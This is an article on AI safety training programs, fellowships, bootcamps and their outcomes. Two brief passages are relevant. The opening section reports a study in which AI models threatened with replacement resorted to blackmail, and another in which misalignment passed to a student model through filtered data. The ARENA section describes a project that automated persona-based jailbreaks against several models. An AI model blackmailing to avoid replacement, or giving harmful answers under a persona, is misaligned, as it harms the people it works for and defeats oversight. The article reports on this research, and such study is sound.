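# Training programs and fellowships for entering AI safety research

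## What the programs are and how they developed, 2015 to 2026

AI safety training programs are courses, research projects and paid fellowships that prepare people for a field few universities teach as a separate subject. They range from weekend hackathons to several years of doctoral funding. Nonprofits run most of them, and since 2025 some companies that build the most advanced AI have run their own.

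AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Some of it is policy and governance work on what laws, standards and company rules should require. The rest is technical, and includes two projects by fellows at the AI company Anthropic. (Fellows are participants in a fellowship, who usually receive a stipend and are not employees of the host.) Anthropic reports that in a project on "agentic misalignment", fellows placed 16 leading AI models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When the scenario threatened a model with replacement, or set its goals against the company's, models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail. In a project on "subliminal learning", a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the preference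 too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behavior passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when both came from the same base model.

People have learned to do such work mostly outside degree programs, largely because the field was so small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. When the field was that small, it had hardly any professors to supervise a doctorate, and no standard degree led into it. Growth has only partly eased this. Some jobs now draw hundreds of applicants, 80,000 Hours reports, but only a small fraction have what the employer is looking for, and experienced managers are so rare that researchers end up managing out of necessity.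 An organization can therefore be short of staff and still have no room for a beginner. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the research fellowship MATS, also describes a field that is hard to break into even though many organizations are hiring. A short program offers a way around this by giving the newcomer time with a mentor, an established researcher who supervises the project, and a piece of work to show an employer.

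### Kinds of program

These programs have no official classification. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular in the field, sorts them in a grid by track (technical, policy or generalist) and by how ready entrants should be. Its author filled in the grid with the help of an AI model and calls the result "somewhat vibes based". One commenter found it "wild" that two part-time programs, SPAR and AI Safety Camp, were in the same box as ERA, a full-time fellowship.

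Fellowships differ widely in their terms. MATS, the largest of the full-time research fellowships, ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) promised $5,000 a month, a further $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. The listing *Astra Fellowship* offers five months at the Berkeley research center Constellation, with $8,400 a month and a research budget of about $15,000 a month. In policy, GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* offers three months on a project that the fellow chooses, with a seminar series. Doctoral funding goes to fewer people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) names 14 fellows from 240 applications. AI Safety Türkiye's *Newsletter 5*, apparently from autumn 2024, advertised two programs that require less commitment, a 12-week online course from the training nonprofit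 BlueDot Impact and a three-month online edition of AI Safety Camp.

| Kind of program | What it assumes of entrants | Length | What it gives | Common next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course (BlueDot Impact) | Interest in the subject | Days to about three months, often part-time | Set readings and guided discussion | Hackathon, bootcamp or part-time team |
| Hackathon (Apart Research) | Almost nothing | Usually a weekend | A first small project | Part-time team |
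| Engineering bootcamp (ARENA) | Programming and some mathematics | About a month, full-time | Practice in building and examining AI models | Research fellowship or engineering job |
| Part-time research team (AI Safety Camp, SPAR) | Some knowledge of the field | About three months | A first supervised project, usually without pay | Paid fellowship |
| Full-time mentored fellowship (MATS, Astra) | Earlier research or engineering work to show | Ten weeks to about six months | Stipend, computing budget, mentor, office | Further funded months, a safety job or another fellowship |
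| Company fellowship (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Strong research or technical ability | Four to five months | Stipend, computing budget, mentors from the company | Job at the company or at another safety organization |
| Policy fellowship (GovAI, Horizon) | Interest in policy; backgrounds vary | Three months for research, longer for placements in government | A research project or a post in a government office, and contacts | Think tank, government or company policy job |
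| PhD funding (Cooperative AI Foundation) | A research proposal and a doctoral place | Several years | Funding and support during the degree | Academic or other research post |
| Residency or founder program (Generator Residency, Catalyze Impact) | Knowledge of the field and a project to start | A week to several months | Advice, contacts and help with a launch | A new organization or a job running programs |

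Few people work through these in order. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for* says people usually take an introductory course, apply to the competitive paid fellowships just to check, fall back on unpaid programs such as SPAR, and then apply to the paid ones again. Roman, in *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, thinks applicants with no other experience have little chance at MATS and should hear about BlueDot, ARENA and SPAR first. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit of 17 programs, cites a collection of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships. In that collection, 13 people had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA.

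Some people skip stages. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a PhD, earlier machine-learning experience or published papers, and it has taken fellows from physics and mathematics. Weronika Zurek, a psychology graduate who had organized volunteers for an animal-welfare group and founded a student group in Kraków, joined Astra in January 2026 on a track for people who build up the field instead of doing research. Others take one fellowship after another in place of a job, which Roman calls "fellowship hopping" and lists among the leaks in the system.

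### From summer retreats to company fellowships

The earliest of these programs came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the mathematics of keeping highly capable AI under control. MIRI lacked people who could contribute to that work, so in July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught workshops on reasoning, ran a three-week program to train some. The organizers planned it at short notice and would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They thought it would not have been possible a year earlier, before the risks of AI became a respectable topic.

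The following year's program lasted two weeks. *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) gives its aim as "helping new researchers contribute to MIRI's technical agenda". A separate three-week colloquium series brought in established researchers from universities and industry. By August 2019 the summer program was in its fifth year. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program applications open* (2019) describes an extended retreat for mathematicians, computer scientists and programmers, with reasoning exercises, a grounding in MIRI's view of the problem and several days of research alongside its staff. These programs all trained people for one institute's agenda and depended on its staff being free to teach.

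Remmelt (2018) proposed AI Safety Camp in *Proposal for the AI Safety Research Camp*, which identified the bottleneck as the small number of experts available to train or organize aspiring researchers. To use those experts' time more efficiently, participants would work in teams on concrete projects intended to lead to publishable papers. *AI Safety Research Camp*, a fuller version of the plan, also presents the camp as a way for people unsure about research to try it in less time than a master's degree or PhD would take. International volunteers organized the camp over video calls, and it first ran in Gran Canaria in April 2018, then in Prague that October. According to *What is the AI Safety Camp?* (2018), groups of three to five people studied online for seven weeks and then met for ten days of intensive work. Their topics ranged from decision theory to policy, a wider range than any one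 institute's program covered.

Applicants to a camp still needed to know the subject, and in 2018 they had to learn it from scattered papers and blog posts. The AGI Safety Fundamentals course provided a syllabus in 2021. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.) The researcher Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum, and small groups discussed the readings each week with a facilitator. BlueDot Impact, founded the same year, took over the course and has since reached more than 7,000 people through its courses, according to 80,000 Hours.

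Reading did not teach anyone to build or test a model, however. By the winter of 2021–22, the research was shifting from mathematics on paper toward experiments on language models, which needed engineers. In January 2022, Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit doing such experiments, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), about three weeks of full-time exercises for people who could program but had little practice with neural networks. ("Alignment" is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend.) ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, later built on MLAB's material and turned the format into a recurring course in London. *Programs Directory*, a personal list of openings, lists ARENA's eighth edition for May and June 2026.

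MATS started in the same winter as MLAB but addressed a different problem, a shortage of supervision. By then, some newcomers had the background to do research but knew no researcher who would take them on, while researchers had little time to find, house and manage assistants. MATS found and managed the assistants, and mentors supervised their research. According to 80,000 Hours, MATS began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. It first took open applications in summer 2022 and had about 446 alumni by around January 2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution.

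Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates a sharp rise in public awareness of AI from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The first international AI Safety Summit met in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. More people wanted to enter AI safety, and many of them already had careers in other fields.

In late 2024, Anthropic announced a fellowship for researchers and engineers who were interested in safety research but, in its words, "unsure how to pivot into the field". The company had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and the fellowship turned such collaborations into a regular program. The pilot was to take 10 to 15 fellows for six months, with the aim that each would produce a paper as first or joint first author. By autumn 2026, Anthropic counted more than 200 fellows in total, and the term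 was four months.

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot to support independent research and "develop the next generation of talent" (OpenAI, 2026). This is a vaguer account of the problem to be solved than any of its predecessors began with. The first cohort runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and may use desks at Constellation in Berkeley, but have no access to the company's internal systems.

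Meanwhile, the success of research programs had exposed a newer gap, a shortage of people to run them. 80,000 Hours reports that thousands of people applied for a policy fellowship at the nonprofit IAPS, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. Astra's track for running programs had two fellows in the first half of 2026, according to Zurek. Constellation and Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, replaced that track with a separate program, the Generator Residency. In the autumn, MATS added a track for founders and field-builders and moved from two cohorts a year to three.

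### The scale in 2026

The most widely repeated estimate of the programs' combined size is Zurek's. In spring 2026, she estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programs that year. She based this on the posts and documents she could find about hiring and training in the field, and on her own research into fellowships, which she had not yet published. She did not give a count for each program, so readers cannot check the total. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* relies on the estimate, with the caution "if that is roughly right".

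Kairos and Constellation have made a similar estimate. According to 80,000 Hours, they expect around 2,000 research fellows and only around 300 non-research fellows to train in 2026. This supports Zurek's estimate somewhat, but the two may not be independent, because she was a fellow at Constellation when she made hers. If either estimate is right, one year's graduates probably outnumber everyone who worked full time in the field in 2025.

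The best-known fellowships account for only a modest part of the total. MATS took about four years to reach its 446 alumni, and Anthropic's 200 or so fellows are spread over more than one year. (Many more people apply; *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants to the summer 2026 MATS cohort alone.) Most of the 2,000 must therefore come from other programs, probably including large part-time ones such as SPAR, and the total could change a good deal depending on whether those are counted. It may also overstate the number of people, since someone who finishes a part-time project in spring and a paid fellowship in autumn could be counted twice.

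## Introductory courses and hackathons

Far more people take an introductory course than enter a research fellowship. BlueDot Impact runs the best-known courses and says on its *About us* page that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its courses are free and online, and most people start with AGI Strategy.

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course takes 25 hours, spread over either five days or five weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for three hours, then spend two hours on Zoom with a facilitator and about eight others. People have to apply, but BlueDot says it cares about what they will do next, not about their CVs. Recent groups have included teachers and lawyers. Those who finish receive a digital certificate.

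The BlueDot Impact syllabus from September 2026 begins with the competition to build AGI and the causes of AI progress. The third unit covers three routes to harm: people losing control of AI, authoritarian rule, and biological weapons. In the fourth, participants compare strategies for avoiding these harms and examine objections to those strategies. In the last unit, they choose an area to work in and make a plan, so about a fifth of the course is career planning.

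People who want more can take a specialized course. The list below combines the catalog from BlueDot Impact with the individual course pages.

| Course | Time | Intended for | Expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | About 2 hours, alone | Anyone | Nothing; no application |
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Career changers and serious newcomers | Some reading about AI |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | Researchers, engineers, strong students | The basics of how language models are trained |
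| Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours | Policy staff, and technical people considering policy | AGI Strategy, ideally |
| Biosecurity | 30 hours | Engineers, scientists, policy staff, entrepreneurs | No biology |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | Engineers and new researchers | Coding, and ideally the technical course |

BlueDot also uses its courses to find people, and in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* it describes itself as running "a talent pipeline, not just a course". During a course, staff look for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. Graduates can apply for up to $20,000 for a small project or event, or for between $20,000 and $200,000 if they are leaving a job to enter the field. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists an eight-week, in-person Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco, next running in February and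 March 2027, with flights, housing and food paid. BlueDot also offers a week-long program for would-be founders.

### From a reading group to a recruiting operation

The AGI Safety Fundamentals course began as preparation for a Cambridge reading group on technical AI safety papers. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the group, recalls in *How educational courses help build fields* (2024) that newcomers came once, could not follow the discussion and did not return, while experienced members grew tired of explaining the same ideas. Dewi Erwan, who later co-founded BlueDot with Bernardi, worked with Richard Ngo on the curriculum, and they tried it on a couple of groups in Cambridge. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened applications online, and 230 people from around the world applied.

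Some people in the field objected that a serious person could already learn from the original papers and posts, as they had done themselves. Bernardi agrees that people who could do this were likely to make good researchers, but says that even they lost time finding the important material. Others feared that the course would draw attention to AGI and lead more people to build it than to make it safe. Bernardi thought this was a reasonable worry before ChatGPT. The organizers answered that most applicants said they wanted to work on safety, but this does not show what those applicants went on to do.

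The team set up BlueDot in 2022 to focus solely on the courses. According to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the alignment course in early 2023 consisted of eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project, at about four hours a week. In 2026, participants can finish the technical course in six weeks or six days, and the project has become a separate course.

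The redesign was partly a response to advances in AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering and did much better than earlier models on tests of coding and mathematics. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, from 2025, says that staff then reviewed their courses closely and judged them too narrow for the changes they expected. They interviewed more than 50 experts, who disagreed about strategy. Some wanted governments to control the training of powerful models, while others preferred decentralized development and a society better able to withstand attacks.

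BlueDot adopted "defence in depth" rather than picking a side. Under this engineering principle, a system should have several independent protections because any one may fail. The new courses would train people to prevent the training of dangerous models, detect dangerous abilities, constrain what models do, help society withstand attacks, and adapt to the economic and political changes that follow. These goals require many more occupations than alignment research, including treaty negotiation and cybersecurity. The broader scope also left less room for older topics. A commenter on Bernardi's post had already noticed in 2024 that the alignment course no longer covered agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems), the kind of work that MIRI's summer programs taught.

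BlueDot Impact reports 400 participants in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It began running monthly courses in 2025. In 2022 it struggled to find enough facilitators and sometimes messaged acquaintances at the last minute. By 2024 it employed facilitators who each led five to ten groups and had to pass a mock discussion before starting.

### How many people finish

Bernardi puts completion at about 20% for large open online courses and 75% to 80% for BlueDot's, though he says in a comment that the higher figure came from memory. He defined completion as attending all eight discussions.

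*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants in a course that ran from June to October 2024 attended the eighth session and 50% submitted a project. BlueDot rated 56% of the submitted projects as high quality, so 28% of participants produced a high-quality one. Only 36% of participants had submitted a project in the course that began in March 2024, and 17% in the one that began in February 2023. Jones thinks the rate rose because the course kept each group together for the project, gave people templates and checked on their progress each week. If so, many of those who submitted nothing in earlier courses had needed more structure, and their failure to submit was weak evidence that they were unsuited to research.

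According to the retrospective, participants learned the main techniques very well. Their judgment of which research ideas were worth pursuing mostly improved from "poor" to "okay", and some never understood why the field worries about catastrophe. Hiring managers had told BlueDot that newcomers lacked critical thinking, clear writing and research judgment. Jones rates the course "okay, but not excellent" on skills.

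### The claim about jobs

BlueDot claims on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months" of finishing a course. The 2026 audit of 17 programs found no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method behind the number. The claim was still on the homepage in mid-November, with all three still missing.

The 25% figure, which would mean 2,500 of 10,000 people, is hard to reconcile with BlueDot Impact's other numbers. In *Startup studio*, from late 2025, BlueDot estimated that about 2,000 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety. In 2025 it also counted around 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs", out of some 5,000 people trained, while its technical course page mentions only "100s" now working to make AI go well. Part of the discrepancy could arise because not everyone who starts a course graduates, many graduates are too recent to count, and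 an "impactful role" could be a job in biosecurity or government. But a reader cannot tell which explanation applies, so the 25% cannot be used as a placement rate.

BlueDot has published much better data on an earlier group, the 342 people it offered places on its alignment course in 2022, out of 450 applicants. Staff judged from the application forms that 18 of them already worked on AI safety. In early 2024, staff checked everyone's public profiles and sent out a survey, and found 123 (36%) working on it more or less full time. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already said in 2022 that they wanted such a career. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot believes most of them would not have entered the field without the course.

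By BlueDot's own interpretation, the course brought in somewhat fewer than 20 people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, or at most about 6% of those offered a place. It may also have helped some of the 85 find work sooner, but the evidence for that is their own survey answers. Bernardi, who helped run the 2022 course, doubts that anyone can do much better, because "people take your course because they're already interested in the topic". Most participants had read a book or several blog posts about AI safety before they applied.

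That objection holds for surveys of participants, but less so for other methods. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked up their careers in the same way. They were presumably weaker candidates on average, so the comparison would overstate the course's effect, but it would at least show how many interested people enter the field without taking the course.

The 2022 result may not hold for later courses. The effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had promoted AI safety for years before any course existed, and Bernardi describes the resulting backlog of motivated people as ideal conditions for starting one. BlueDot has since had to recruit more widely. Jones reports that it advertised the June 2024 course on five platforms, three of which brought in nobody it accepted. LinkedIn did best, at about £228 for each accepted applicant.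 The first AGI Strategy courses, however, attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. If one of them starts a safety company, BlueDot can claim some of the credit, but the founder already knew how to start companies.

Jones explains that BlueDot does not measure its effect more directly because graduates often need further training before they contribute much, so results arrive slowly and the course's share in them is hard to isolate. BlueDot therefore judged its courses by attendance, ratings and projects while working internally on a better measure. These measures are a sensible way to improve a course, but they do not support claims about jobs.

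### Student groups and short workshops

Many students study the same material in a university group. BlueDot Impact lets local organizers run independent versions of its courses. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the student group's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that meets in small sections led by teaching assistants. Having no work between meetings makes it easier to keep up with than BlueDot's course, and presumably less demanding.

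People disagree about whether such groups should exist alongside a free professional course. *Why not just send people to Bluedot*, a 2025 forum post, concedes that a local course will be less polished but argues that a young person who knows the organizers is more likely to give the subject the benefit of the doubt. A commenter doubted this, reasoning that the best course should make the best first impression. Neither side offers data. A local group that meets in person may well keep people who would drop out of a course held over video calls, but it depends on the students running it that year.

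Kairos, founded in mid-2024, began by starting and supporting university groups through its Pathfinder program. It has since received $50 million from the field's largest philanthropic funder. The Global Challenges Project runs workshops of about three days on the risks from AI and biotechnology. Lens Academy has tried a six-week course built around a single book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its founder, commenting on *Reflections on Lens Academy*, calls the book imperfect but relatively compelling on the danger of AI taking over, and plans to add material on the field and on what to do next. A single book is easier to follow than dozens of separate readings, but it gives beginners mainly one side of a disputed question.

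### Hackathons

Apart Research, a nonprofit, runs hackathons it calls sprints, usually over a weekend, online and at local sites. Participants form small teams, choose a problem within the sprint's theme and submit a short report by the end. Judges familiar with the field then score the reports and comment on them. Apart invites some of the strongest teams into a part-time remote fellowship, where its staff help them develop their work into a paper.

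A project from January 2023 shows how much people can accomplish in a weekend. Joseph Miller and Clement Neo wanted to know how GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, chooses between "a" and "an". The model writes one word at a time, so it has to choose before writing the noun. They gave it two nearly identical passages, one leading to "a pear" and the other to "an apple". Then they copied the model's internal activity from one passage into the other, a piece at a time, to see which piece changed the choice. They found that a single neuron mattered a great deal for predicting "an".

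The weekend hackathon ended without an explanation of what activated that neuron. About a year later, Neo, Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez had developed a general method for tracing neurons of this kind back to attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier words. In their 2024 paper, they reported that some heads responded to a particular context and activated the neuron for the word that fitted it.

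Apart had trouble funding itself in 2025 and appealed to the public for donations. It survived, and was still running programs in 2026.

A good sprint report is evidence that someone can narrow a question quickly, get an experiment working and explain the result. It is poor evidence of whether they would persist through months of failed experiments, and in a team report it may be unclear who did what. A course gives an organizer several weeks to watch how a person reasons and whether they keep attending, and Bernardi suggests that employers could use course assignments as small work tests. But the project in BlueDot's 2024 course allowed only 20 hours, which several participants found too short for anything substantial, and many got stuck on the programming. Bernardi notes that teaching machine learning takes weeks or months of full-time work, so neither format leaves time for participants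 to learn the technical skills they lack.

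## Machine-learning engineering bootcamps

Bootcamps teach machine-learning engineering skills through several weeks of full-time programming. Participants build small versions of modern AI systems, usually in pairs, and then examine their internals to see how they work.

The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) set the pattern for later bootcamps. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure (2021) planned it for about 20 people, and 28 took part. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who had co-founded App Academy, a commercial coding school. Applicants had to be strong programmers and know roughly a year's worth of university mathematics.

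According to Redwood Research, participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day. In the first week, they built an image-recognition network layer by layer and wrote a simple copy of PyTorch, a software library many researchers use to build neural networks. The second week covered the language models BERT and GPT-2. The third covered reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its successes, and ways to split training across many chips. An optional fourth week was for projects.

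Shlegeris wanted people to build many small things before they tried to reproduce whole papers, because they would find out much sooner whether each attempt had worked. Some participants were surprised that the bootcamp covered so little alignment. Shlegeris thought alignment research on AI systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so people could learn the skills first and apply them to alignment later.

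MLAB also helped Redwood Research recruit staff. Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first course, although about two-thirds of the participants were students who could not yet take a job. Redwood ran MLAB again in August 2022 and says it has no plans for a third course.

### ARENA week by week

ARENA combined MLAB's exercises with material from a deep-learning course by the researcher Jacob Hilton, according to O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 ARENA course. The eighth course, ARENA 8.0, ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026 at LISA, a shared office for AI safety organizations in London.

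The first week is optional and covers neural networks, which are programs with very many adjustable values called weights. Participants learn how backpropagation computes which way to adjust each weight to reduce the network's errors. Only two people skipped it.

The second week covers transformers (the design behind current language models) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Participants reproduce results from important papers and train linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal activity contains a particular piece of information.

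In the third week, participants write reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error. They then apply the technique to language models, with rewards based on people's preferences between answers. ARENA 8.0 added a newer method in which a computer checks each answer, as it can in mathematics.

The fourth week covers evaluations, tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Participants describe a possible harm, use a language model to generate test questions about it, and build agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps). New material in 2026 covered AI control, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm.

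The last week combines a small research project with career advice. One 2023 project automated a way to get around the safeguards on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Vicuna by having the models play characters willing to give harmful answers. The attack succeeded on all three models in tests covering 43 kinds of misuse.

A normal day starts with a lecture, followed by exercises in pairs. Anyone who gets stuck can call a teaching assistant over Slack. At the end of the day, participants fill in a two-minute form, and ARENA's software uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. ARENA reports that participants in the eighth course disagreed most about pair programming, though many considered it the most valuable part. About ten of the 26 criticized the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and some participants got through only about half of the interpretability material.

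### An example: building a small transformer

A transformer predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. To build one, a participant first writes code that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector to mark the token's position.

The next step, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The code multiplies each token's vector by three sets of weights to produce three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query of token *i* with the key of each token *j* up to and including *i*:

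score(*i*, *j*) = (query of *i* · key of *j*) / √*d*

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results, and *d* is the length of each vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1 by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the third token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first, second and third tokens, the shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The code mixes the three value vectors in those proportions and adds the result to the third token's own vector. A small neural network then processes that vector, and a final set of weights converts it into a score for every token that could come next.

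Each step takes only a few lines of code, but mistakes can be hard to notice. During training, the program processes a whole passage at once, so the code must stop each token from drawing on later ones. If a participant forgets this, the program still runs and its results look excellent, because the model can copy the next token instead of predicting it. The model fails only when it has to write new text. A good partner or teaching assistant will ask why the results are so good.

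At MLAB, participants checked their finished version of BERT by loading the original model's weights into it. Their version would behave like the original only if they had written it correctly.

Once the model works, participants can study how it makes its predictions. Transformers with at least two layers often develop "induction heads", which continue patterns from earlier in the text. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a passage and "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. Participants can find these heads by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, then checking which heads attend from each token in the copy to the token that followed it in the original.

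Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated their confidence in building a one-layer transformer at 6.6 out of 10 before the course and 9.2 after it. One said the day spent building GPT-2 felt "like I learned months of work in just a few hours".

### Who gets in

ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous course. Applicants took a coding test and then had an interview. ARENA's report lists 30 offers in its summary but 35 in its main text, with eight of the 35 people unable to come. The course started with 27 people, and 26 finished.

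ARENA selects for programming ability, and also for how likely applicants are to work on safety, because the same skills are useful for general AI development. It says it is not "a true entry-level AI safety programme". The seventh course drew more mid-career software engineers than a later course with 26 participants. Twelve of those 26 had a PhD or were working toward one, and eight came from AI safety jobs, independent research or other fellowships.

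### What the ratings show

Participants rated their skills before and after the course on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table also includes data on the seventh course from ARENA's previous report.

| Subject | ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 (29 people) | ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 (26 people) | Weeks to learn it alone, ARENA 8.0 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 6.2 to 8.7 | 5.7 to 8.0 | 2.6 |
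| Interpretability | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 1.3 |

(For interpretability in ARENA 8.0, the main text gives the final rating as 6.3.)

Everyone answered both surveys, so the gains do not come from unhappy participants failing to reply, and people probably learned something from weeks of supervised practice. But the ratings measure confidence, and people's standards can change as they learn. Beginners may not know enough to see what they are missing, while people who have just met a difficult subject may rate themselves low because they now see how much there is to learn. When ARENA asked about this at the end of the eighth course, most participants thought their first ratings had been about right, a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves, and two said they had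 overestimated.

Questions about specific tasks are more informative because people can judge whether they could build a certain program more easily than they can judge their expertise in a whole field. Participants' confidence in building one standard kind of reinforcement-learning agent rose from 3.3 to 7.9, a larger gain than for the subject as a whole, but they did not have to build the agent again without help.

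The ratings are even weaker evidence for comparing courses. Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated their starting skills lower than the previous group did in three of the four subjects, although their selection was more competitive. ARENA suggests that the many PhD researchers from other fields were more aware of what they did not know. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a difference between two groups' ratings may have little to do with skill.

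ARENA already tests applicants' coding, so it could also set a practical test at the end of the program. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures other than self-reports and proposed judging projects on depth of understanding, originality and code quality. The 2026 reports still rely mainly on surveys.

The estimates of time saved have a similar problem, because participants were guessing how long the material would take to learn alone, which they had not tried. Their estimates total 9.6 weeks for material that the course covers in four, excluding the project week. Most of the saving is in the first three subjects. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in little more than the week they spent on it.

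Six of the 26 finishers had full-time AI safety positions starting within four months, but all six had secured them before the course began. ARENA can claim more credit for two others, who said being at ARENA and LISA had led directly to the hiring processes they were in. Eight more were applying for jobs and five planned to. ARENA calls this an "exceptional return", which is hard to justify from a survey on the last day. A follow-up after a year would be much more useful, ideally with rejected applicants for comparison. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found no such comparison from ARENA or any of the other 16 programs it examined, though it credits ARENA with reporting limitations alongside its results.

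### Shorter and part-time courses

ML4Good runs a shorter version of the format that lasts eight days. ML4Good (2026) advertised four residential camps in Britain and France for that autumn, each for about 20 people, with free teaching, housing and meals. It looks for people who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, and it asked participants in an earlier round to prepare for 10 to 20 hours.

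An older version of the course, ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0*, drew on MLAB and ARENA but spent more time on strategy and governance. ML4Good now has a separate track for people interested in policy, operations or media. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a project manager with no background in machine learning, who applied partly to find out whether the arguments about AI risk would hold up in discussion with people who took them seriously. *What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) describes a five-day version for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals, most of whom had little or no earlier contact with AI safety events. They studied how companies train and test AI models so that they could question suppliers' safety claims. The format is still short, intensive and residential, but here it has little to do with engineering.

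In 2026, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only to apply for funding. The assessment includes the response rate to its alumni survey, an attempt to estimate outcomes for alumni who did not respond, and the full cost per outcome. This is unusually open, since only two of the 17 programs in the audit, which did not cover ML4Good, published a response rate and only one published a full cost per outcome. ML4Good also chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, which makes it harder to select whichever result looks best. The assessment had no comparison group, so its cost per outcome is the cost per graduate who reached a given position, including those who would have reached it without the program. ML4Good says it aims to add a comparison for its next cohort.

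TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people who cannot leave work or family for a month. Its first course met in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, using ARENA's materials. Participants worked in pairs in person, and one teaching assistant helped the pairs in both cities remotely. The full ARENA curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at this pace, so the organizers left out reinforcement learning.

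TARA selected 21 people from 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got it back, with a little extra, if they attended at least ten sessions and completed a project. The course cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, but it would have cost more if it had paid for its venues and for the work that volunteers did. Three participants found part-time AI safety work through their projects, and another joined a research program. The organizers thought they should have done more to help people find a next step. Changing partners every week caused problems when one person in a pair was much more experienced.

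### What a bootcamp adds to free materials

Anyone can now work through ARENA's exercises on its public website, so a bootcamp has to offer something a motivated person cannot get at home. Participants' answers suggest that bootcamps help people finish material they might not finish alone. One ARENA 8.0 participant said faster learning was not the main benefit, and that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". TARA's graduates put their chances of finishing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, though that curriculum is longer than the course they had finished, and people who have just enjoyed a course may underrate the alternatives.

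If structure is the main benefit, TARA suggests that participants can get it without spending a month in London. Living and working together does make it easier to meet people. When ARENA 8.0 participants described the most valuable thing they had gained, 18 of the 26 mentioned skills and 12 mentioned personal connections. Many said they had learned most about the field over lunch and dinner at LISA with researchers from other organizations.

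AI coding tools could weaken the case for these bootcamps. A model can now write a small transformer in seconds and explain every line, so learners can use it as a tutor at home, and employers have less need for people who can write such code. If AI tutoring were a good substitute for the course, participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the material alone should be falling. These estimates totaled 9.4 weeks for ARENA 7.0 and 9.6 for ARENA 8.0. The curriculum grew between the two courses, which may hide some improvement, but there is no sign yet of a large one.

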